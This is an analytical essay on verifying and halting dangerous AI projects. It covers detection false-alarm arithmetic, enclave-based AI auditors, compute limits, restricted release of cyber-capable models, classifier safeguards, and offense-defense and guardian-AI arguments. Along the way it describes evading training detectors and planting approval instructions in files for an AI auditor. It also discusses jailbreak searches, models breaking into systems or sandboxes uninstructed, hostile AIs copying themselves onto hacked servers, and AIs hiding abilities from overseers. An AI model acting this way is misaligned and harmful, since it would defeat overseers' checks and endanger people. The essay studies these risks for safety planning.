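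$$\frac{5 \times 0.99}{5 \times 0.99 + 99{,}995 \times 0.01} \approx 0.49\%.$$

Checking the flagged jobs again by a different method can reduce the number of false alarms. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 10 false alarms remain.

| Checks that flag the job | Dangerous jobs flagged, out of 5 | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flagged jobs that are dangerous |
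|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.95 | 1,000 | 0.49% |
| Two, independent | 4.90 | 10 | 33% |
| Two, where the second clears only nine in ten of the false alarms | 4.90 | 100 | 4.7% |
| Three, independent | 4.85 | 0.1 | 98% |

Each extra check also adds a chance of clearing a dangerous job by mistake. The chance of missing at least one of the five dangerous jobs is about 5% with one check and about 10% with two.

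Most of the benefit of combining checks depends on their errors being independent, which requires different kinds of evidence. If a harmless computing job draws power in a regular rhythm, two meters on the same power line will probably both mistake it for training, but an inspector who reads the code probably won't. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure and treats them as complementary, which the arithmetic supports.

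The imaginary detector is somewhat better than Rahman and Tajdari's, which correctly flagged 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. With those rates, the 100,000 jobs would produce about 3,060 false alarms, and only 0.16% of all alarms would be real. Rahman and Tajdari measured these rates on 30-second samples, so a monitor that ran all day would have many more chances to be wrong. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. But that rate is based on a single alarm, which is too few to establish it, and an inspector could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run would set off many at once.

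Watching for longer also helps. Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day of observations and cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per run. At that rate, the 100,000 jobs would produce about 100 false alarms. A developer who used the best disguise still escaped 13% of the time.

Someone has to investigate the remaining alarms, and inspections are scarce. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Americans wanted seven. War on the Rocks recounts that instruments of the time could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and that each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Even seven inspections a year would cover very few of a thousand alarms. An AI could investigate all of them, and this may be its most useful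 contribution. But if the same model both raises the alarms and investigates them, it may repeat its own mistakes, and the second check will be much less useful than it appears in the table.

### An inspector that can keep a secret

A power meter can't show what a model is for. Two training runs of the same size could produce a weather forecaster and a system that designs pathogens. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the code, the data or the finished model, which companies and governments most want to keep secret. War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos, which a satellite can identify, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre falls between the two because it is easy to see, but its chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

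Some of this inspection already happens. Barnett and colleagues rate outside testing of finished models as technically ready. Tests give the most direct evidence of a dangerous capability, but they come late, and a model may behave differently when tested. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Chinese technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but that the rules give no independent evaluator an ongoing place inside a laboratory during development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such embedded evaluators, but US regulations don't require them. Rivals would find it hard to accept each other's evaluators, because the evaluators would remember what they saw.

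An AI inspector could read all the secret files, report only whether the developer had kept a rule, and then forget everything. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

1. The owner of the files records a digital fingerprint of each one, so that any later change is detectable.
2. An AI auditor starts up in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot look into or alter.
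3. The outside party asks a question, and the auditor searches the files for the answer.
4. A filter lets only four answers out: true, false, unsure or error.
5. Both the owner and the auditor sign a record of which files the auditor read.

The number of questions is also limited, because someone could otherwise extract a secret one answer at a time. With four possible answers to each question, each answer reveals at most 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most $40 \times \log_2 4 = 80$ bits. That is far too little to copy a model, but enough to establish whether a training run stayed within its limit.

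Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 public codebases that accompany computer science papers, and asked whether each one implemented what its paper described. When given the wrong papers, the prototype correctly answered "no" every time. It also detected that Rowstron's draft paper described a limit on questions that was missing from the code. It did less well on vaguer questions, such as whether the code was of production quality. The answers should not depend on the paper, but 18 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers.

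This prototype is an advance on what existed when Barnett and colleagues gave automated auditors a low grade in 2025, but it is still far from a treaty inspector. Rowstron emulated the enclave, did not check every answer by hand, and sent the files to a commercial AI model for analysis, which few governments would allow for their own secrets. The owner could also plant instructions in the files telling the auditor to approve them. The prototype cannot reliably prevent this, though it would leave signed evidence of the attempt.

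The files might also have little to do with what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a group of computers and the outside world as a partial solution. An inspector could then check a developer's claims against this record. Recording traffic would not help with undeclared computers, because a developer would not connect the recorder to a secret second data centre.

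Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a similar inspector and ask how to stop someone from stealing its weights. A developer with a private copy could test files against it until some passed, much as Rahman and Tajdari's evader did with the stolen detector. Both sides would want to check the inspector for hidden loyalties before accepting it, but a closer check would also teach them more about how to fool it.

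### Halting the project

Ways to halt a project differ mainly in whose cooperation they need. A legal order needs a government with authority over the developer and a penalty the developer takes seriously. It does the least harm, because the equipment survives and a court can reverse a mistake. It fails against projects that are secret, foreign, or run by the government itself.

Sometimes a government lacks the legal authority to stop a dangerous project. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed a White House accord on safety controls. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord doesn't legally require the companies to change anything. They "believe" that each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, but they say only that they "will" meet regularly to set standards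 and best practices. The writer used to negotiate agreements for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. According to Zhao, China's binding rules depend on whether a company offers an AI service to the public, so a project that offered none might escape them. AI could help a regulator notice that a company was breaking an order, but it can't give the regulator legal authority it lacks.

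Cutting off a project's chips or cloud services requires suppliers to cooperate. A cloud company can close an account quickly, but it has to know what the customer is doing, and a developer can split a training run between several companies so that each sees only a small part. An AI that compared customers across companies might notice this, if the companies agreed to share their records. Refusing to sell chips to a project works more slowly and doesn't affect the chips it already has.

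A country can easily switch off its existing AI chips if it keeps them all in a few monitored buildings, because each operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. Barnett and colleagues grade controls that a data centre could install, such as kill-switches for chips, as technically ready, but they give a low readiness grade to hardware features that would enforce limits on how people use the chips. They also consider a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, which would matter a great deal if compute is about to grow tenfold in two years, as they expected in 2025. Rivals could easily verify this halt because chip factories are large and expensive. Any of these cut-offs could also harm ordinary businesses that depend on the same data centre or supply of chips.

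Covert disruption, meaning secret damage to a project's computers, data or power, needs nobody's consent, which makes it the main option against a hidden project or a hostile government. But it requires secret access and accurate knowledge of the target. The developer may restore everything from backups and then hide more carefully, the damage may spread to other people's systems, and a government that traces the attack may regard it as an act of war. There is little public evidence on how well it would work against an AI project. Barnett and colleagues mention sabotage in only one sentence, as a threat that states could use to deter each other.

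AI would probably make more difference to attacks than to legal orders or cut-offs, because OpenAI's models have already broken into real systems without being told to. Those uninstructed break-ins are also the best reason to hesitate before using AI for attacks. False alarms would also do the most harm with attacks. In the example with 100,000 jobs, a guardian AI that attacked after a single check would attack about 200 harmless jobs for every dangerous one.

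### Keeping it from restarting

A halted project can start again. The staff still know how to do the work, and developers save copies of the weights during training, so they can resume from a copy at another site. If the model is already finished, they can run it without any more training. Barnett and colleagues note that governments would then have to control who runs existing models, which is much harder than controlling a few large training runs.

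Chips are the easiest part of a stopped project to keep under control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. The checks would require hardly any AI, because a meter that reads zero is easy to interpret. If every new chip also went straight into a monitored building, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. An AI could watch for signs that the old team had regrouped elsewhere, but this would mean keeping people under surveillance for years after they had stopped.

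Meanwhile, the amount of compute that a dangerous project needs would keep falling. Proposed agreements often set a limit on training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a level above which training would be illegal, and these levels range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so any fixed limit becomes less strict over time. If efficiency improves by a factor of $r$ each year, a training run that needs $C_0$ FLOP today will need

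$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

after $t$ years. A run that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today would need about $4 \times 10^{24}$ after three years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about $5 \times 10^{23}$ if it improved sixfold.

Nobody knows exactly how fast better algorithms are reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that this compute halved about every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold improvement each year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months (about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). The estimate leaves out more recent advances, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer, so the current rate could be higher. It could also be lower for a small hidden project, if some of the improvements only work in very large training runs.

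| Improvement per year | Compute needed after three years, starting from $10^{26}$ FLOP | Chips needed for a job that takes 10,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 1,700 |
| 3-fold | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 370 |
| 5.3-fold | $6.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 67 |
| 6-fold | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 46 |

The last column assumes the same type of chip and the same training time, so better chips would lower the numbers further. A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Within three years, a project of that size would shrink well below that limit even at the slowest rate in the table, and at the sixfold rate it would fit in half a container.

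A developer could also obey a fixed limit and still build a much more capable system. At the threefold rate, a legal run of $10^{26}$ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP today, which is above the legal maximum in all four proposals.

One response is to limit capabilities instead of compute, but a model's capabilities are difficult to measure before it is trained. Another is to ban research that makes training more efficient. Barnett and colleagues think this may be necessary, and it would require defining the forbidden research and finding a way to monitor the researchers. Governments could also lower the compute limit every year. This would keep up with efficiency gains if they guessed the rate correctly, but it would bring more and more ordinary work under inspection. If the number of jobs to check grew from 100,000 to a million and still only five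 were dangerous, the detector with a 1% error rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

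## Holding a dangerous model back while defences are built

Inspecting and shutting down other people's AI projects is still mostly a proposal, but AI companies already practise a milder kind of prevention on their own products. When a developer finds that a new model has a dangerous capability, it keeps that capability from most users and gives it first to people who can use it for defence. Rival projects continue, but the developer hopes that by the time they catch up, better defences will limit the damage their models can do. This can work only if the developer stays ahead for longer than the defenders need.

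### Why the largest developers get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a head start is likely to exist at all. They write the performance $p$ that a developer gets for an investment of $i$ dollars as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)),$$

where $f_h$ turns dollars into compute and $f_a$ turns compute into performance. Both functions improve over time, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

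Cheaper training spreads abilities to more developers (the "access effect") and lets each developer build a better model on the same budget (the "performance effect"). Large developers benefit too, so by the time a small company can afford to match an old frontier model, the large ones have built better models. If performance has no ceiling, the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first, including the dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues want developers and governments to prepare during what they call the "critical period", the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors.

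A rough calculation gives the length of this period if money were all that mattered. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, and that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years. A given ability then becomes four times cheaper each year, and a developer that spends $k$ times less than the leader is behind by

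$$T = \frac{\log k}{\log 4} \text{ years.}$$

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 1.7 years behind, and one with a hundredth would be about 3.3 years behind.

Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and now publish less about their methods, both of which lengthen their lead. Theft and open release shorten it. A performance ceiling also shortens it, because once the best model is about as good at a task as any model can usefully be, the others catch up.

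Some dangerous capabilities may first appear outside the large developers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about $10^{20}$ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took. A small team could plausibly be the first to build a dangerous biological tool with a similar amount of compute. A large developer may also fail to notice a capability until after it has released the model, in which case attackers and defenders learn about it at the same time.

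### Who got access in 2026

The clearest case of holding a model back is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. It is so good at programming that it can find serious flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available, and would release models of this class widely only when it had new safeguards.

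Anthropic gave the model to defenders instead, through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

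Later that month Anthropic tried releasing two models together. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that everyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5. This arrangement lasted a few days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

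In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it believes the government had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It says it had seen a demonstration, which found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders have mostly Anthropic's account. Whoever was right about the risk, the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the model was meant for.

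Anthropic has kept the paired design. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with stricter safeguards on Fable (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. By then, the cybersecurity programme had merged with Glasswing into a system with three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

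OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen this access through a programme called Daybreak.

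Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Fable and the public version of Astra are available and have the dangerous ability, but refuse to use it. This lets millions of people benefit from everything else the models can do, but anyone who gets past the safeguards has the dangerous ability too. A developer can also avoid teaching a model the ability in the first place, so that bypassing its refusals cannot bring the ability out. While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited their gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says they are roughly level with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, in those areas.

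But the restricted model may not be far ahead of the others. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off. Because the flaws were public, some may have appeared in the training data. If the gap is this small, though, most of the protection comes from the safeguards on widely available models rather than from restricting Mythos.

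### How the safeguards work

The main safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and estimates how likely they are to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system withholds the answer. Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks such as writing attack code. When they block a request, an older and less capable Claude model answers it instead.

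Lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks requests stops more misuse but also blocks more honest users. Most people who ask about software flaws have no criminal plans, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless, for the same reason that most alarms from an accurate detector of secret training are false. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 and that its safeguards are equally robust, though outsiders have to take much of this on trust. If the report is correct, the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones.

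The hardest requests to classify are those that an attacker and a defender would word identically. By Anthropic's account, the technique behind the June directive was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The code's owner might ask for this every day, but an attacker could use the flaws Fable finds to break in. A classifier can't determine from the text alone who owns the code, so the companies also check who their customers are before giving them the stronger version.

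People also look for "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request so that the safeguards fail. Testers from the American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find one. It says it aims to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to notice quickly when somebody uses one.

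Detecting misuse requires a record of what customers do. An attacker can split a job into small requests that each look harmless, so Anthropic monitors patterns across many requests and keeps most customers' data for 30 days. Some companies do not want their data stored. For them, Anthropic is testing a system that runs the monitoring inside the customer's own infrastructure. Until they adopt it, eligible customers may keep using the models without storage, which leaves a gap in the record.

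Detecting distillation also depends on comparing many requests. The roughly 24,000 accounts in the campaigns Anthropic reported averaged about 670 exchanges each, which an ordinary business could send. The developer can spot the operation only by looking at what the accounts have in common, such as nearly identical prompts, the same payment details, or an unusual focus on one valuable skill. It can then close the accounts together.

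A developer can also make each answer less useful for copying the model. The model's reasoning is often the most valuable material for distillation, so companies try to keep it hidden. A feature in Fable prevents customers from editing the model's earlier context to extract its reasoning.

Anthropic says the techniques in Fable 5.2 reduce the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. At 90%, a distiller would need ten times as many accounts for a campaign of the same size, or about 240,000. At 99%, it would need 2.4 million. Those would be serious obstacles, although the percentages come from the company, and distillers will presumably change their methods.

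### The length of the head start

Open-weight models matter most here, since nobody can restrict them after release. In May 2026 Epoch AI put open models about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

In June, Anthropic gave a longer estimate for Mythos, saying it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had Astra by September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although the two companies' tests are not directly comparable.

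These gaps are much shorter than differences in spending would suggest. In the calculation above, a four-month lag would mean that the leader spends only about 1.6 times as much as the follower, and a seven-month lag would mean about 2.2 times. If the real difference in spending is larger, the followers must be getting help from somewhere, and distillation is an obvious possibility. In that case, lags measured on publicly available models may understate the head start that a withheld model gets, because nobody can distil a model they can't use.

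Even so, a few months is not long in software security. The head start was still clearly worth having for the defenders who had it. By late May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

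Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, the freely shared code that much of the internet runs on. This went more slowly because, for most flaws, somebody has to reproduce the problem, judge how bad it is and write a report. Then the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to write and test a patch. The model's assessments helped but were not enough on their own. Of 1,752 flaws it rated high or critical, human reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

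Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet, so it probably understates how long patching takes.

The Decoder gives the totals for flaws of every severity on that date, and Anthropic (2026) has since published newer totals on its public dashboard.

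| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that maintainers had heard about by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have no known patch more than five months later, a period longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the whole head start. At the average pace since May of about three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the current backlog.

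The true picture is probably somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check describe problems that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, went through 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

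Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports Stenberg's experience and a harsh assessment by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public register, only 15 of them new since September, and 1,654 duplicate entries. Anthropic's dashboard total is higher, at 629, because it includes fixes that the register does not yet show. If many of the reports are duplicates or mistakes, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but the programme is also wasting the time of the people it depends on.

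A patch protects only those who install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw in copies that haven't been updated. AI models are good at working backwards from a patch to the weakness it repairs. @IT's *「脆弱性報告数が別次元に」 Mythos一般公開を恐れる前に、推奨される7つの優先対策* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's advice to security teams, warns that attack code now appears within hours of a patch. Security researchers conventionally keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes earlier, so that people have time to update, but an attacker with a good enough model can start work as soon as the patch is out.

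Companies that control their own code can move much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a public Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the company launched Claude Security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *AI thinks different*, that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The worst delays are in shared projects that everybody relies on but few people are paid to maintain. Paying more maintainers might therefore do as much good as keeping a model secret for another month.

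### Could defence make prevention unnecessary?

If defenders could fix everything in time, it would matter less who else had a dangerous AI. Software offers some of the best conditions for this. A single patch can protect every copy of a program, and developers can search new code for flaws before they release it. The supply of flaws might also run out. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla says that each round of work with successive Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1, so the supply does not appear to be close to running out.

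Other fields are less promising, because defence may be so much harder than attack that a better model is of little use to the defender. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, quotes a general test from Eli Tyre, who has tried to work out when somebody would have to stop hostile AIs before they exist. In Tyre's analysis, defence is not enough if conflict between powerful AIs comes down to some method of attack that meets both of these conditions:

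- It favours the attacker over the defender, or favours the more intelligent side over the side with more resources.
- Somebody can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

Nuclear weapons meet the first condition, because missile attacks are very hard to stop. They do not meet the second, because building them requires scarce materials and large facilities, which has helped governments keep the number of nuclear powers to about nine. If every decisive weapon were this hard to build, governments could control the weapons and would have less need to control the AIs.

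Tyre thinks that powerful AIs will probably meet both conditions, because an attacker can choose the method. Suppose there are ten possible methods, each with an independent 10% chance of meeting the conditions. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a defender who is safe against most kinds of attack may still be vulnerable to one of the others.

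However, an advantage in one area often fails to win a war. In the First World War, German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping, but Germany still lost. So the attacker needs a method that is decisive by itself. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) favour many layers of imperfect defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. They concede that these defences fail if victory in a single domain is enough for a takeover.

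They also worry that defenders have to obey the law. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money and hire people with it. An AI that follows its owners' wishes must stay within the law because its owners are liable for what it does. A defensive AI run by a private security company could do little outside its clients' systems. A police AI would have wider powers, but could act only within its own country and after somebody had broken a law. A military AI could act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war. None of them could easily stop an AI that gained power by legal means, such as persuasion. Governments could relax the rules for defensive AIs, but this would create new dangers.

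The disadvantage is smaller if the hostile AI has escaped from its owner, since the owner can then give permission to stop it. Legal status also helps the defender, which can openly raise money, hire staff, speak to the public and work with the authorities, while a hostile AI has to hide or deceive people to get the same things. otto.barten and Martin do not claim to know which side these differences favour overall.

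Defenders may also have stronger models and run more copies of them. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers can use their lead to find weaknesses before less capable models do. Even if a performance ceiling removed the lead in quality, these developers could run many more copies than a small group. This works best against individuals and small groups, because a hostile state would be much closer to the frontier and could also run many copies.

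The argument also depends on the leading developers being able to control their own models. If advanced AI is hard to control, it is also hard to use for defence, and a developer that slows down to work on safety will lose some of its lead. To respond fast enough, a defensive AI might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. To protect people from manipulation, it might have to read their private messages. These powers would make it much like the surveillance systems that defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

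Herd expects defence to fail eventually, even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants. As more people acquire AIs that can improve themselves, somebody will tell theirs to hide, build up strength and attack first. Better network security does little to stop an opponent who is quietly building factories somewhere else. He thinks a handful of governments might manage to coexist, though not indefinitely.

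One reader replied that this argument undermines itself. If attacking first is so effective, a responsible group with the first such AI could use it to stop all the others, and the dangerous situation would never arise. Herd answered that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the first to attack would probably be the most ruthless. Commenting on otto.barten and Martin's proposals, he called defences of this kind a stopgap that would improve safety for months to years.

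Pilz and colleagues are less pessimistic about defence in general, but they accept that it will not work for everything. They want governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and to prepare ways of restricting them.

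## Whether capability or alignment is the harder requirement

Where defence falls short, somebody has to stop dangerous AI before anyone uses it. A guardian AI can help only if it is capable enough to succeed and its owners can control it while it works. Meeting both requirements is hard because a more capable AI is usually harder to control.

### A simple model

Two levels of capability describe the problem:

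- R is the least capability at which a guardian AI can do its job.
- S is the greatest capability at which available methods keep it safe.

A plan is feasible only if an AI can be capable enough to do the job without being too capable to control.

Nobody can measure either level, so this example uses an arbitrary scale and invented values, with S set at 50. A company acting alone needs a guardian AI with a capability of 70, because it has to find projects without anyone's records and shut them down against their owners' will. With treaties and inspection rights, governments hand over the records and let inspectors in, so a capability of 40 is enough. With the same safety methods, the company is 20 points short, while the treaty plan has 10 points to spare.

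That margin shrinks as rivals improve, because their projects become harder to find and their AIs become better at fighting back. If R rises by $r$ points a year and safety research raises S by $s$ points a year, a plan that is feasible today stops being feasible after

$$T = \frac{S - R}{r - s} \text{ years,}$$

provided that $r$ is greater than $s$. If R rises by 4 points a year and safety research makes no progress, the treaty plan remains feasible for 2.5 years. If S rises by 2 points a year, it remains feasible for 5. The company acting alone needs safety research to outpace its rivals. Even if S rose by 8 points a year, it would need five years to close the gap.

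The safety measures may also make the guardian AI worse at its job. This loss is the alignment cost, often called the alignment tax. If safety measures remove a fraction $c$ of the AI's performance, the condition becomes

$$R \le (1 - c)\,S.$$

| Alignment cost | Usable capability when S = 50 | Margin over R = 40 | Time until rivals use it up, at 4 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 10 | 2.5 years |
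| 10% | 45 | 5 | 1.25 years |
| 20% | 40 | 0 | None |
| 30% | 35 | −5 | Not feasible to begin with |

A loss of only 10% of capability halves the time available, because it comes entirely out of a small margin. A safety method that reduces capability by more can still be worth using if it raises S by enough. For example, a method that reduces capability by 30% but raises S from 50 to 80 leaves 56 points of usable capability. If it raised S only to 70, it would leave 49, and the owners would be slightly better off without it.

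The plans also depend on whether anyone can build a capable enough AI. Let F be the frontier, the capability of the best AI that the guardian's builders can make. Ignoring the alignment cost, they can use AI only up to the lower of F and S. When F is 30, the treaty plan fails for lack of capability. When F is 45, it works. When F is 80, the company acting alone still fails, but now only for lack of alignment. Companies have strong commercial reasons to raise F and weaker ones to make AI safe for a job this dangerous. Capability is therefore likely to be the harder requirement at first, and alignment later, as AI improves.

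### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar window in *AI for AI safety* (2025). In his "sweet spot", AI is capable enough to greatly improve the world's safety efforts but could not yet take over, given the countermeasures people have. He divides these efforts into safety progress (better ways to build and control AI), risk evaluation (finding out how dangerous a system is) and capability restraint (holding back development that is too dangerous). A guardian AI mostly does capability restraint.

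Carlsmith's sweet spot is roughly the range between R and S, and it exists only if R is below S. The sweet spot ends once an AI could take over if it tried, whereas S can be higher, because an AI that could take over but reliably wouldn't try is also safe.

One criticism is that these categories treat capability as a single quantity. An AI might find software flaws better than any person but be very bad at running a factory or planning a war, so it could be past the sweet spot for one kind of work and short of it for another. The three kinds of safety effort also need different skills. An AI can help to evaluate risks by reading test results, but to disrupt a hidden project it has to break into well-defended computers without being noticed, and that ability would also help it begin a takeover. The window for capability restraint could therefore be empty even if the window for risk evaluation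 is wide. R and S have the same weakness, so it is better to estimate them separately for each task.

People may also not notice when the window closes. They would have to judge both what the AI can do and how good their own countermeasures are, and an AI that hid some of its abilities would still appear to be inside the window.

### Is there a weak pivotal act?

Yudkowsky thinks that R is above S for every plan that would work. His best-known statement of this is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that he first published in 2022. The argument goes roughly as follows:

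1. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. If all the powerful developers hold back, they only delay this.
2. The leader therefore has to use its AI for a pivotal act that stops the others.
3. People cannot already do this themselves, because their opponents are about as able as they are and do not want to be stopped. The AI has to do things that people could not work out how to do.
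4. An AI with that much ability is not "passively safe", meaning safe just because it is weak.

He concludes that there are no weak pivotal acts, and that nobody should expect to find one by being clever. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He also doubts that developers can keep the useful skills and leave out the dangerous ones, because skills carry over to similar tasks, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Mythos Preview is some evidence for this, since its skill at programming also made it good at breaking into software.

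The other half of the argument explains why S is low. A developer cannot train an AI by letting it make lethal mistakes and correcting it afterwards, so the developer has to train it in safe conditions and hope that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may appear only in very capable systems. For example, an AI has little reason to deceive its operators until it is clever enough to get away with it. The developer also cannot rehearse an act like burning all the world's GPUs, because people would notice the attempts.

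S also depends on how much risk people will accept, and Yudkowsky would accept a great deal. He says he would take a powerful AI that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is pessimistic even by that standard, but he thinks the problem is solvable in principle. He writes in the MIRI essay that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He is pessimistic because people have limited time and cannot retry after a fatal mistake.

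The weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument is the claim that the AI has to do things people could not work out for themselves. People often fail to do a job because they lack time, money or permission, even when they know how. An AI no cleverer than a good inspector could still check thousands of data-centre alarms. Yudkowsky might reply that this works only where a government has let the inspectors in, so most of the protection comes from the treaty. That is fair, but it means his argument is much stronger against a guardian AI acting alone than against one with inspection rights.

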